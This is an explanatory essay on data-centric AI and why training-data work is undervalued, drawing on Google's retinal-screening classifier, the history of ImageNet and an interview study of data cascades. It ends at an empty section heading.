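# Data-centric AI and the undervaluing of training-data work in machine learning

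## What data work is and what the claim of neglect says

In machine learning, a program (the model) learns from examples (the training data) instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Building such a system takes both model work and data work. Model work means designing or changing the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), its training objective (the quantity that training is meant to increase or decrease) or its optimisation method (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters). Data work means collecting, labelling, cleaning, filtering, mixing, documenting and maintaining the training data.

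Many researchers hold that the field undervalues data work. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, a Google study, that developers have less incentive to work on data than on almost anything else in AI, and that they see it as "operational" while admiring the invention of new models. Data-centric AI, a research programme promoted by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, aims to improve systems by systematically improving their data, often without changing the model. Model-centric AI improves the model while keeping the dataset fixed. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* that neither term means the same as "data-driven". A data-driven team lets data guide its decisions but may still spend nearly all its effort on the model.

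### From a photograph to a trained classifier

Doctors examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can do the same. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes one such classifier, built at Google, in enough detail to follow the labour step by step.

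The team first collected the photographs from clinics affiliated with EyePACS, a telemedicine system for retinopathy screening, from three eye hospitals in India and from a public dataset. It received them without details that could identify patients.

The next step was annotation, which means adding labels, ratings or written answers to data, usually by paying people to do it. Here, each label was a grade on a five-step scale from no disease through mild, moderate and severe to "proliferative". EyePACS graders had given each eye a single grade based on three photographs. The researchers copied that grade onto all three, accepting that it might not fit each one. Ophthalmologists graded part of the collection separately, image by image. For a small subset, three retina specialists graded alone and then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, a procedure called adjudication.

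Adjudication is slow and expensive, but on the test photographs it identified cases that individual grading and majority votes missed. Working alone, the specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the three of them, after discussion, judged to be moderate or worse. A majority vote caught 88.1%, missing nearly one case in eight. A panel of ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist then reviewed why the ophthalmologists' majority vote had differed from the consensus. The most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny lesion that can be the only sign of early disease. The second most common was marks from the camera, often dust on the lens, that look like disease.

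Data work also includes curation, which means choosing, filtering and combining data for a purpose. In eye screening, much of it concerns image quality. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* reports that a team in Singapore trained a similar classifier on 76,370 photographs and removed those that senior graders found too poor to grade. Google's team kept more of the lower-quality photographs, and about 12% of the training photographs with a recorded quality assessment were not fully gradable.

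Finally, the team divided the photographs into three sets. The model learned from a "train" set of about 1.67 million. The researchers used a "tune" set, made up of the 3,737 adjudicated photographs, to choose between versions of the model. For the final test, they used a "clinical validation" set of another 1,958 photographs, from patients who appeared in neither of the other sets.

On the model side, Krause and colleagues replaced the image-recognition architecture Inception-v3 with its successor, searched more widely for good training settings, and combined the predictions of ten separately trained models. They also raised the input image size from 299 to 779 pixels a side. They treated this as a model setting, but it could as easily count as data work, since it changes how much of each photograph the model receives.

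They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Higher resolution alone raised it to 0.960. The final system also had a larger training set, a new architecture and a combination of ten models, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining gain came from the data. Combined changes like these are normal, and Zha and colleagues note that production teams tend to alternate between changing the data and changing the model.

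### Training data and evaluation data

The 1,958 test photographs are evaluation data, the examples on which people test a trained model, so the classifier did not learn from them. Work on training data can produce a better model, while work on evaluation data changes only what people know about the model. In the Google figures, for example, the original model scored 0.952 when the specialists' majority vote served as the answer key and 0.942 on the same photographs when the adjudicated consensus did.

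The names for these sets are inconsistent. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "validation data" as examples that developers use to tune a system, and "testing data" as examples used for an independent check before sale. Google's "clinical validation" set is therefore testing data in the Act's terms, and its "tune" set is validation data. The tune set is hard to classify under any naming scheme, because the model never learns from it directly but people pick the model that does best on it. Here "evaluation data" means the independent test set.

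Evaluation data can decide which system a hospital buys. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three companies' classifiers on photographs of the same 250 patients in northern India. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes that a system correctly clears, ranged from 14% to 96%. One product flagged retinopathy in 446 of 500 eyes, while the reference grader found it in 133. The comparison required local photographs and careful labels, but no changes to the models.

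Poorly chosen evaluation data can also hide a fault, as seems to have happened in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested Google's classifier on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it caught, was 0.97, against 0.74 for human graders. When the system went into 11 Thai clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The test could not have revealed this problem because all its photographs were gradable. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist on another day.

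Data work continues after a model is deployed. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Google system that has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, the team drew some 400 images at random and had three ophthalmologists grade each one, for a total of 4,537 images. The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%, and it still referred the few cases it under-graded to a clinic. It judged 20.9% of the images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. The 97.0% covers only gradable images on which the graders reached consensus, so it again leaves out the hardest photographs.

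### Fixed data or a fixed model

Researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a shared task with fixed evaluation data and a score. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, describe benchmark datasets as infrastructure that other researchers build on while the labour of making it goes unnoticed. Entrants in a conventional benchmark contest are given the training data and try to produce the best model, whereas entrants in a data-centric contest are given the model and try to produce the best training data.

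| | Model-centric project | Data-centric project |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Training data | Architecture and training settings |
| Varied | Architecture, objective, optimisation | Labels, choice of examples, added examples |
| Same in both | Evaluation data and score | Evaluation data and score |
| Eye-disease version | Train a newer architecture on the same photographs | Have specialists re-grade the photographs, then retrain the same architecture |

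*DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) describes an early data-centric contest in recognising handwritten Roman numerals. Entrants received a starting dataset to improve, with a cap on its final size. By changing only the data, they raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with a human level of 90.2%. The organisers had expected entrants to win by fixing bad labels, but selecting examples and generating altered copies of them worked better. The 21-point gain shows that data work can greatly improve accuracy when the starting data are poor. The contest does not show whether data work matters more than model work, because entrants were not allowed to change the model.

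### Who does the work

"Data workers" covers three groups with very different jobs. Researchers who build and publish datasets are rewarded with accepted papers, citations and academic posts. Engineers run data pipelines, the software that gathers, checks, filters and delivers data inside an organisation. They are rewarded with salary and promotion, and little of their work is published. Annotators mostly work for pay and seldom have any claim on the resulting paper or product.

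The roles of researcher and engineer overlap. *The Grind for Good Data* (2022) drew on interviews with 19 people at 13 organisations, all with experience of building datasets, whose job titles ranged from student to software engineer. Annotators vary even more. Sambasivan and colleagues describe many of the people who prepare and curate data as underpaid and overused, and cite research on frontline health workers in India who earn very little for their data work. Brant and colleagues' annotators, however, were American board-certified ophthalmologists. Some people involved in data work fall outside all these groups. The Thai nurses collected data whenever they took a photograph, and *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) also lists database, legal and licensing teams. Because these people's situations differ so much, a finding about the prospects of one is weak evidence about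 the prospects of the others.

### Three claims inside one complaint

Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022) reports the biomedical data scientist James Zou as saying that data-centric approaches "have been undervalued", which could mean at least three things. The reward claim is that data work earns less reward than model work. The shortfall claim is that people do less data work than would be worthwhile. The harm claim is that this shortfall makes systems worse or harms someone. These claims can be true or false separately, and they need different evidence.

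The reward claim is the easiest to test. Interviews can show what practitioners believe about status and careers, but those beliefs may be wrong. Records of papers, citations, job advertisements and salaries measure rewards more directly, but they do not explain them. A pay gap might reflect prejudice against data work or the number of people who can do each job. A fair comparison also needs people of similar skill and effort in both kinds of work.

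The shortfall claim is that an extra hour or dollar would improve a system more if it went to data than if it went to the model. Spending records alone cannot settle this, since a company might spend enormous sums on data and still stop too early, or spend little because little more would help. The best evidence is an experiment that gives both kinds of work the same budget and compares the results. Google's eye classifier shows how hard it is to judge from outside. Krause and colleagues adjudicated a number of images equal to only 0.22% of the training set, and wrote that having American ophthalmologists relabel the whole enlarged collection would be prohibitively expensive. That could be neglect or a sensible use of money. Training on adjudicated labels and measuring the difference would help show which, but they left that experiment for future work. The answer also depends on whose benefit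 is counted, because a dataset that a hundred other teams will reuse may be well worth building and still be a poor investment for the team that builds it.

Researchers can start testing the harm claim with audits, in which they inspect a dataset and count its wrong labels, duplicates or missing groups. An error count does not establish harm, because a model may learn well from flawed labels. Stronger evidence comes from correcting the data, retraining the model and comparing the results, or from tracing a failure in use back to its source. Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for the chain of harmful later effects that a data problem sets off. In one of their examples, eye-disease models trained on clean images failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. Other cases, such as the rejected photographs in Thailand, are harder to classify. Those rejections meant lost time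 and travel for patients, and more training on dim or blurred images might have prevented some of this. But *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a remedy that changed the procedure, by having specialists review the ungradable images before anyone sent the patient on, so part of the problem was how the clinics used the system.

The three claims do not always hold together. If a company pays annotators badly but still buys all the labels it could use, the reward claim holds and the shortfall claim fails. A field can honour dataset builders and still get too few datasets if good ones cost more than any research group can afford. A shortfall may make a photo-sorting app slightly less accurate without hurting anyone. People who complain of neglect often also assume that data work is scarce because it goes unrewarded. If they are right, raising the reward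 should produce more and better datasets. Researchers can test this against the records of conferences that have begun to reward datasets.

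## How data preparation came to be treated as routine

The habit of holding the data constant and competing on the method comes largely from US government research on speech recognition. From 1987, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, organised most of its speech and language work around "common task" problems, according to a 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

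### The common task method

In a common task, a sponsor chooses a problem, such as transcribing spoken questions, and pays for a corpus, a collection of recordings or text with the correct answers attached. The sponsor releases part of the corpus for training, keeps the rest for evaluation, and decides how to score systems, for example by the share of words they get wrong. Participating teams build whatever systems they like and run them on the evaluation data. Then everyone meets to compare scores and explain how the systems work.

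Pallett wrote the rules for an early round at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. His procedures called for both recordings from a shared speech database and "live talkers". A contractor who tests on private recordings can report almost any accuracy, and the AAAS abstract traces the whole arrangement to an attempt to prevent fraud. The abstract suggests that its more important effects may have been to help newcomers join more easily and researchers communicate faster.

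Doddington recalls in *CSR Corpus Development* that common corpora received "major emphasis" in this programme from the very beginning. After about five years of work on the Resource Management corpus, DARPA commissioned a new one with an unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech. So the common task method doesn't require anyone to neglect data, but it does take data work out of the competition, because teams earned their standing from their scores and no team could raise its score by improving the shared corpus.

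Academic machine learning adopted shared datasets without a sponsoring agency. In 1987 David Aha and fellow graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, set up an online archive that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers donated small tables describing irises, mushrooms or credit applicants, and others downloaded them to compare learning algorithms. A researcher could test an idea on a dozen problems without collecting any data or knowing the subjects involved. Most of the files included the correct answer for every example, and no agency was prepared to replace them when they became outdated.

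ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, later brought back the central organiser and the hidden answers, on a far larger scale.

### How ImageNet was made

Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images. When Fei-Fei Li entered the field in the early 2000s, focusing on data was "fairly contrarian", as Li and Krishna recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), and the most popular dataset for recognising objects covered only twenty kinds of object. As a doctoral student, Li built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories, checking the pictures herself over a few months, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to build a dataset covering nearly every kind of object that has a name.

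ImageNet (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". To find pictures for each concept, the team sent the concept's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines limited the number of results per query, so the team added variants ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, but typically only about one web search result in ten showed the right thing.

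People therefore had to check the candidate images. Li first hired Princeton undergraduates, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take more than 18 years this way. They cut the time to about two years by moving the work to Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had recently opened where people do small tasks for small payments. Li and Krishna report that roughly 50,000 people in 167 countries did the work. For each task, a worker read the definition of a concept and picked out the images in a set that contained the object.

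The team had to work out when to trust the workers' answers, because people agree more readily about which pictures show cats than about which show Burmese cats. For each category, the team first collected at least ten votes on every image in a random sample, then used them to estimate how reliable any later pattern of votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that the picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The team kept collecting votes on images in difficult categories until it reached a set level of confidence. When a separate group of people checked 80 categories, they judged 99.7% of the images correct on average, though later auditors, who asked stricter questions, have judged a smaller share correct.

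Deng and colleagues also ran a small experiment that people would now call data-centric. They used a simple classifier that finds the 100 stored images most similar to a new photograph and uses their labels to decide what it shows. The classifier did better with images that workers had checked than with the raw search results. A more elaborate matching method, working on full-size pictures, did substantially better still, so their results support spending effort on both the data and the method.

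ImageNet's first release held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By autumn 2011 it had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024).

### Early doubts and later credit

In 2007, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li that she had taken her idea for ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled images, "way too far". *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that senior colleagues at Princeton also discouraged her and that federal agencies rejected her grant applications. A leading vision conference accepted the 2009 ImageNet paper, but as a poster rather than a lecture. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, said that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting (Schwarz, *In the hallways of Princeton,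 a fascination with the human mind*, 2025).

Nearly all this testimony comes from people who worked on ImageNet, speaking years after it made them well known, and stories of outsiders proved right are often exaggerated as they are retold. The poster is weak evidence that the field undervalued data, since most papers at large vision conferences are posters. The failed grant applications are better evidence, because they cost the project money, but low regard for data may not be the only reason they failed. Some reviewers wrote that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that Li was a woman, which suggests sexism.

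Many researchers also doubted, reasonably, that the algorithms of the day could make use of so many images, and for a while they seemed to be right. To attract users to the dataset, Li's team started an annual contest in 2010, the ImageNet Challenge, with 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images. Eleven teams entered the first year and fewer the second. According to Understanding AI, the winners in both years used support vector machines, an established technique, and improved only slightly on earlier work. Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong about the value of such a large dataset.

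In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns in successive layers instead of relying on patterns that researchers design by hand. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. By that measure, AlexNet had an error rate of 16%, compared with about 25% for the leading systems of 2011.

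AlexNet's design was similar to that of networks Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwritten digits. One of his networks from 1998 had 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. Training a network of that size required many more labelled pictures than earlier datasets contained, and graphics processors, chips designed for video games, to process them. When Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a leading computing society, reprinted the AlexNet paper, a former sceptic of neural networks wrote an introduction that gave "a lot of credit" to large labelled datasets and computing power alongside the technical innovations.

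It makes little sense to ask what percentage of AlexNet's gain came from the data. ImageNet had been available for two contests, and neural networks had existed for decades, before the breakthrough. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, each of the elements "needed the other". When a result requires all of its ingredients, the credit due to each can't be calculated, so people divide it by convention.

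As was conventional, the network was recognized first. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a shell company formed by Hinton and his two students. The dataset received substantial recognition later. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* ranks the AlexNet paper eighth among the most-cited papers of this century, and *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025) places the 2009 ImageNet paper in the same top 25. Li was one of seven winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* names high-quality datasets as one of three pillars of the field, alongside algorithms and hardware.

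The field can honour a dataset, but this one became famous through a model and is very unusual. A news report in Communications of the ACM notes that most datasets never have more than a handful of users.

### "There is no data like more data"

Some researchers had praised data for decades, but mainly for its quantity. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to treat speech recognition as a statistical problem. They used large collections of text and recordings to estimate which words were likely to follow which, instead of writing rules of grammar and pronunciation. In 1985 Robert Mercer, a member of the group, coined the slogan "There is no data like more data." Colleagues also attribute to Jelinek a joke, told in several wordings, that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

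In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how the amount of training text affects accuracy in choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Most work on such problems had used a million words or less. Banko and Brill trained several learning algorithms on up to a billion words, and accuracy was still rising at that size. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided time and money between developing algorithms and developing corpora.

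That is a weaker argument for data work than it sounds, because the task was unusual in needing no annotators for its billion labelled examples. Well-edited text already contains the right choice between "then" and "than", so an experimenter can hide the word and use it as the label.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google advised researchers to use the data that already exists at large scale instead of hoping for annotated data that doesn't. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced because people produce transcripts and translations as part of ordinary life. They also argued that simple models with a great deal of data would usually beat elaborate models with less.

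This tradition raised the standing of data as a possession, but probably not the standing of the work of preparing it, because much of the appeal of volume was that it let researchers skip that work. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) describe researchers turning away from skilled, methodical annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire" and towards bulk collection from the web and non-expert labour. They quote a data scientist on the resulting attitude: "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

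ImageNet's makers wanted both scale and accurate labels. Deng and colleagues contrasted it with TinyImage, a collection of 80 million thumbnails from web searches, of which they estimated that only 10% to 25% were clean. After 2012, people could have concluded from ImageNet that a dataset should be large or that somebody should check it carefully. The lesson about size was easier to act on. Deep networks become more accurate with more data, and Hanna and colleagues describe how this gave technology companies a strong incentive to gather as much as possible.

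Preferring volume can still be sensible when labels are free and accuracy keeps rising, because an hour spent collecting more text may well achieve more than an hour spent cleaning the existing text. It is a mistake when labels are expensive or when the collected data contain a consistent error, which more of the same data would repeat.

### Explanations for the low status

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, also see datasets as infrastructure, which people notice mainly when it breaks. They suggest that benchmark contests contribute to this neglect. Because everyone in a contest uses the same data, a paper has to explain only its algorithm, and the dataset stays thinly documented. This hides the decisions and labour behind the dataset, so people treat it as a given and value it even less. The researchers see the same pattern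 in software companies, where managers can measure a product in clicks and views, but the data centres and testing tools behind it get attention mainly when they are blamed for a problem.

Denton and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, proposed a way to make the decisions visible again. They call it a genealogy of data, after the method the philosopher Michel Foucault used to trace how practices that now look natural came into being. They would study the documents that accompany datasets, interview the creators of a few influential ones, examine how those datasets gained their authority, and observe researchers at work in laboratories. This was a research plan and had not yet produced results.

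*Lines of Sight* traces how ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, including racial slurs and other insults as labels for people. Luccioni and Crawford point out that it also inherited categories that no photograph can show, such as "debtor" and "snob". Because "debtor" was on the list, the software searched for images of debtors and workers voted on the results, without anyone on the project needing to believe that debtors look a certain way. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, ImageNet's maintainers cut its 2,832 categories of people to 158.

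The comparison with infrastructure explains well why users stop examining a successful dataset. It can't explain the doubts about ImageNet in 2007, when there was no dataset yet to take for granted. Infrastructure also sometimes gets credit. The list by Pearson and colleagues includes papers on scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and lme4, a tool for fitting statistical models. Researchers evidently do cite the tools they depend on, but citation counts can't show whether they admire the people who make them.

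The division of labour may have done as much to make data preparation seem routine. The ImageNet team used Mechanical Turk for the checking, which turned annotation into yes-or-no questions that thousands of interchangeable people could answer. The team combined the answers by voting, a procedure that treated disagreement mostly as error to average out. The 2009 paper credits six authors and describes the workers as users of an online service.

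Paullada and colleagues object that annotation is interpretation, and that researchers widely fail to recognise this. In ImageNet, one of their examples, workers confirmed that an object was visible somewhere in the picture, so the official label of a crowded photograph may name something in the background. The workers had answered the question correctly. Writing a better question was the skilled part of the job, and that was the researchers' responsibility. Paullada and colleagues also cite Pipkin, an artist who spent hundreds of hours watching an entire MIT video dataset and suggested that the curators of such collections may know them less well than the people paid to label them. This account fits web images much better than medicine, where the annotators are often specialists whom nobody regards as interchangeable.

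Education may then pass the attitude on to students. Both Google groups observe that machine-learning textbooks give data little or no space, and Denton and colleagues cite *Deep Learning*, the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors, as an example. Hutchinson and colleagues add that the field did not recognise data as a specialism. Students who only ever download finished datasets have little reason to see them as somebody's achievement. Still, one named textbook is weak evidence, and the lack of coverage could as easily be a result of data work's low status as a cause of it. Textbook authors may also have found few general principles about data to teach.

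The last explanation concerns which kinds of knowledge people respect. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that Western culture ranks science above engineering because science is universal and abstract, while engineering depends on context and keeps changing. They see model work ranked above data work in the same way. Deciding which categories of people a dataset should contain, or whose photographs are missing from it, takes knowledge of society, which a field that admires mathematics may not count as technical. Unlike the infrastructure argument, this one covers the early doubts about ImageNet. It is hard to test, though, because people can use "technical" to mean whatever the field already admires. The vote-weighting procedure was statistical work, and the team devised it entirely for the data.

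### The case for holding data fixed

There is a less embarrassing reason why model work might rank higher: it might be more useful to more people.

The argument for fixed datasets starts with the need to compare methods. If two teams use different data and different methods, nobody can tell which difference produced the better score, as with the combined changes to Google's eye classifier. A fixed dataset removes this ambiguity, and it becomes more valuable with use because every new result gives later researchers another result to compare with. Hutchinson and colleagues accept this point and call it a "comedy of the commons".

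Using a fixed dataset also makes research cheaper. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. They could transform computer vision with that equipment because Li's laboratory had already paid for the labels, straining its budget for two years.

Another argument is that work on models deserves more prestige because it has wider uses than work on data. A better training method helps both radiologists and translators, while knowing how to tell Burmese cats from other cats is mostly useful for labelling cats. After 2012 many vision researchers suspected that AlexNet's success was peculiar to the contest. Within a year or two, according to the commentary in Communications of the ACM, other groups had adapted its architecture to object detection (locating objects within a picture) and got the best results yet on a different dataset. Deep networks then spread to language.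 ImageNet's photographs, by contrast, cannot be used to train a computer to find tumours. Li and Krishna add that the way they made the dataset doesn't carry over to medicine either, because medical labels need scarce experts and the law restricts who may handle the images.

Keeping the data fixed does help researchers compare models, but a data-centric contest, which fixes the model and varies the data, isolates causes just as cleanly. The argument for fixed data also assumes that the data are in fact fixed. Luccioni and Crawford found at least nine versions of ImageNet in circulation, five official and four unofficial, and a popular online leaderboard listed results on all of them together. Of the 65 published models they examined, 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, and only one on the official 2021 replacement. The full collection never came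 with a standard set of test images, so researchers picked their own at random. Better maintenance would fix these record-keeping failures, but maintenance is data work, so the benefit claimed for fixed data depends on work that earns little credit.

A stronger test is whether the comparisons hold up on new pictures. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images. Every model did worse on them, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. So the methods that came out ahead in a decade of competition on one dataset really were better, at least for pictures gathered in the same way.

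In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt built a counterpart to ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, choosing pictures by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet performed significantly worse on this new set. Shirali and Hardt suggest this is because ImageNet's makers selected pictures by looking at them, which favours simple, stereotypical examples. A lower score doesn't by itself overturn a ranking of methods, but it does mean that a choice made during data collection limits what a buyer can learn from the scores.

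The argument that free datasets make it cheap to enter the field has held up less well. The data stayed free, but Denton and colleagues cite research showing that deep learning came to require computing power and specialised hardware that only large companies and major universities can afford. Free datasets still help everyone else.

The weakest part of the defence is the claim that lessons about data apply only to the dataset they came from. Another team could use the vote-weighting procedure on any labels that people find unequally hard, not just cats. The images also proved useful well beyond the contest. Li and Krishna wrote that by 2022 almost every computer-vision method started from a model first trained on ImageNet, with medicine a prominent exception. Faults spread as well, and researchers found WordNet's offensive categories in several other popular image datasets, including Tiny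 Images, which MIT withdrew.

Researchers can show that a method is general only if it works on many different datasets, which somebody has to build. Denton and colleagues compare benchmark datasets to the fruit fly in biology, which laboratories favour partly because it is convenient. Results from fruit flies may hold for other organisms, but researchers have to check.

The case for keeping a dataset unchanged is good while a comparison is under way but much weaker over many years. DARPA commissioned a replacement for its Resource Management corpus after about five years. The ImageNet Challenge organisers last changed their dataset in 2014, and researchers were still reporting scores on it a decade later.

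## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

The stories about ImageNet's early years come from a few people who built it. Interview studies include more people, but they also depend on what participants remember and choose to mention.

Sambasivan and colleagues, whose study gave the complaint its slogan, interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in India or mainly on projects there, 16 in the US, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Nearly two-thirds were engineers or start-up founders, and 45 were men. All were building systems for uses where errors can hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, loan decisions and landslide detection.

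The researchers recruited people in these fields through developer communities, mailing lists and personal contacts (purposive sampling), and through referrals from participants (snowball sampling). This is a normal way to reach a small, scattered profession, but the sample isn't random, so the percentages describe these 53 people and not AI developers in general. The pandemic also kept the researchers from watching anyone at work, so everything they report comes from what participants told them.

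The researchers read the transcripts, sorted the contents into categories and counted how many participants reported each kind of problem. By this count, 92% (49 people) had been through at least one data cascade, and 45.3% (24 people) had been through two or more in a given project.

### How data cascades start

The study sorts the cascades by trigger. The shares add up to more than 100% because one person could report several triggers.

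| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject area | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The regional groups are tiny. The 12.5% in the American column is two people.

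In the most common kind of cascade, a team trains a model on clean data and then deploys it where the data is noisier. Wind or rain shifts a roadside camera slightly, and a model stops detecting traffic violations. A drop of oil on a microscope image can look like cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after the system was in use.

Another kind of problem arises when developers have to decide what the right answer is in a field they don't know. One participant, who built models from old insurance decisions, estimated that 10% to 15% of those decisions were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct them, so the models learned the mistakes.

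The "conflicting rewards" category is mostly about nurses, forest patrollers and farmers who collect data on top of their ordinary jobs, often for no extra pay. It is less about the prestige of models over data. An American wildlife project got useless location records because people in the field forgot to reset a phone app, which then logged their position every hour instead of every five minutes. A community health worker in India told a start-up founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data were good or not. Paying more didn't always help, because in a few projects high payments led people to collect too many examples of some kinds, which skewed the dataset.

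Documentation failures were rarer but could be serious. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because information about the recordings was missing and its collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team working in Nordic waters kept field notes so thorough that a record of when somebody took lunch later helped it rescue a large part of its dataset.

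A conservation project in India illustrates one of these chains. The developers trained a model on records of past poaching to predict where poachers would strike next, but the records were missing most of the attacks. Testing the model on held-back records couldn't reveal this gap, because those records had it too. After the team deployed the model, the patrollers who received its predictions said that the locations were wrong. The developers discovered how much data was missing only after working through the problem with them. By then, patrollers who were already stretched risked concentrating on the wrong areas and leaving poachers free to work elsewhere. The study describes this as a risk and doesn't report whether it happened.

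Ignorance of poaching is enough to explain this failure, even if nobody involved looked down on data. But participants mostly consulted subject experts only after a model was working poorly, which is easier to explain if developers regard the data as someone else's responsibility.

### Prestige, clients and training

Incentives were one of seven topics in the interviews. Participants described models as the way to get ahead, because a new model could lead to a publication and citations, which made a person competitive for jobs and residencies (temporary research posts at AI laboratories). Improvements to a dataset were hard to track and so hard to reward. The line in the study's title about everyone wanting to do the model work comes from one participant in India.

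Many clients and funders would not pay for careful data collection and annotation, particularly in India and the African countries, where budgets were tight. Participants said that clients expected "magic", meaning high accuracy, and had little interest in how developers achieved it. Some participants admitted to artificially boosting a model's performance for a demonstration. A start-up whose client won't pay for more data work may neglect its data even if it does not look down on that work.

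Participants also said they had learned on practice datasets that someone else had already cleaned. At work, 74% had to collect data from scratch. Many felt unprepared for it, and some gave up on projects as a result. An American academic said that computer scientists "are never trained" in data collection. These accounts are better evidence about education than the missing textbook chapters, because they describe what graduates could not do.

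These admissions deserve some weight because most of the participants were not data specialists with a grievance, and admitting to a rigged demonstration makes a developer look bad. Still, the researchers give precise figures for cascades but don't report how many people said that models bring prestige, so a reader can't tell whether it was nearly everyone or a vocal minority.

### Why 92% does not measure the effect of incentives

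Sambasivan and colleagues write that "conventional AI/ML practices that undervalue data quality" trigger data cascades. The 92% figure can't be used as a measure of the size of that effect.

The study does not report how often cascades happen where incentives favour data work, so its results can't show how much incentives contribute. If 88% of developers at companies that promoted people for good datasets had still been through a cascade, incentives would explain very little of the 92% in the study. If the figure at those companies were 30%, incentives might explain most of it.

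The counting method also raises the percentage. It is a percentage of people, not projects, and the average participant had worked in AI for more than four years. The definition is also broad, covering everything from wasted effort to harm to patients. Nearly all experienced programmers would say that a bug had caused them trouble later on, but this would not show that programmers undervalue code.

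Some causes of cascades, such as cameras moving in the wind and regulations changing, would remain under any promotion policy. The researchers argue that teams could often have avoided cascades by acting early, which is probably right. But they say teams seldom did so partly because data was scarce and they depended on outside partners, as well as because data was undervalued, and they don't estimate how much each reason contributed.

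The 92% figure supports a modest version of the harm claim, that data problems with damaging later effects were common among people building high-stakes systems in 2020. The interviews don't settle the shortfall claim, because nobody estimated what the alternatives would have cost.

### What dataset builders say

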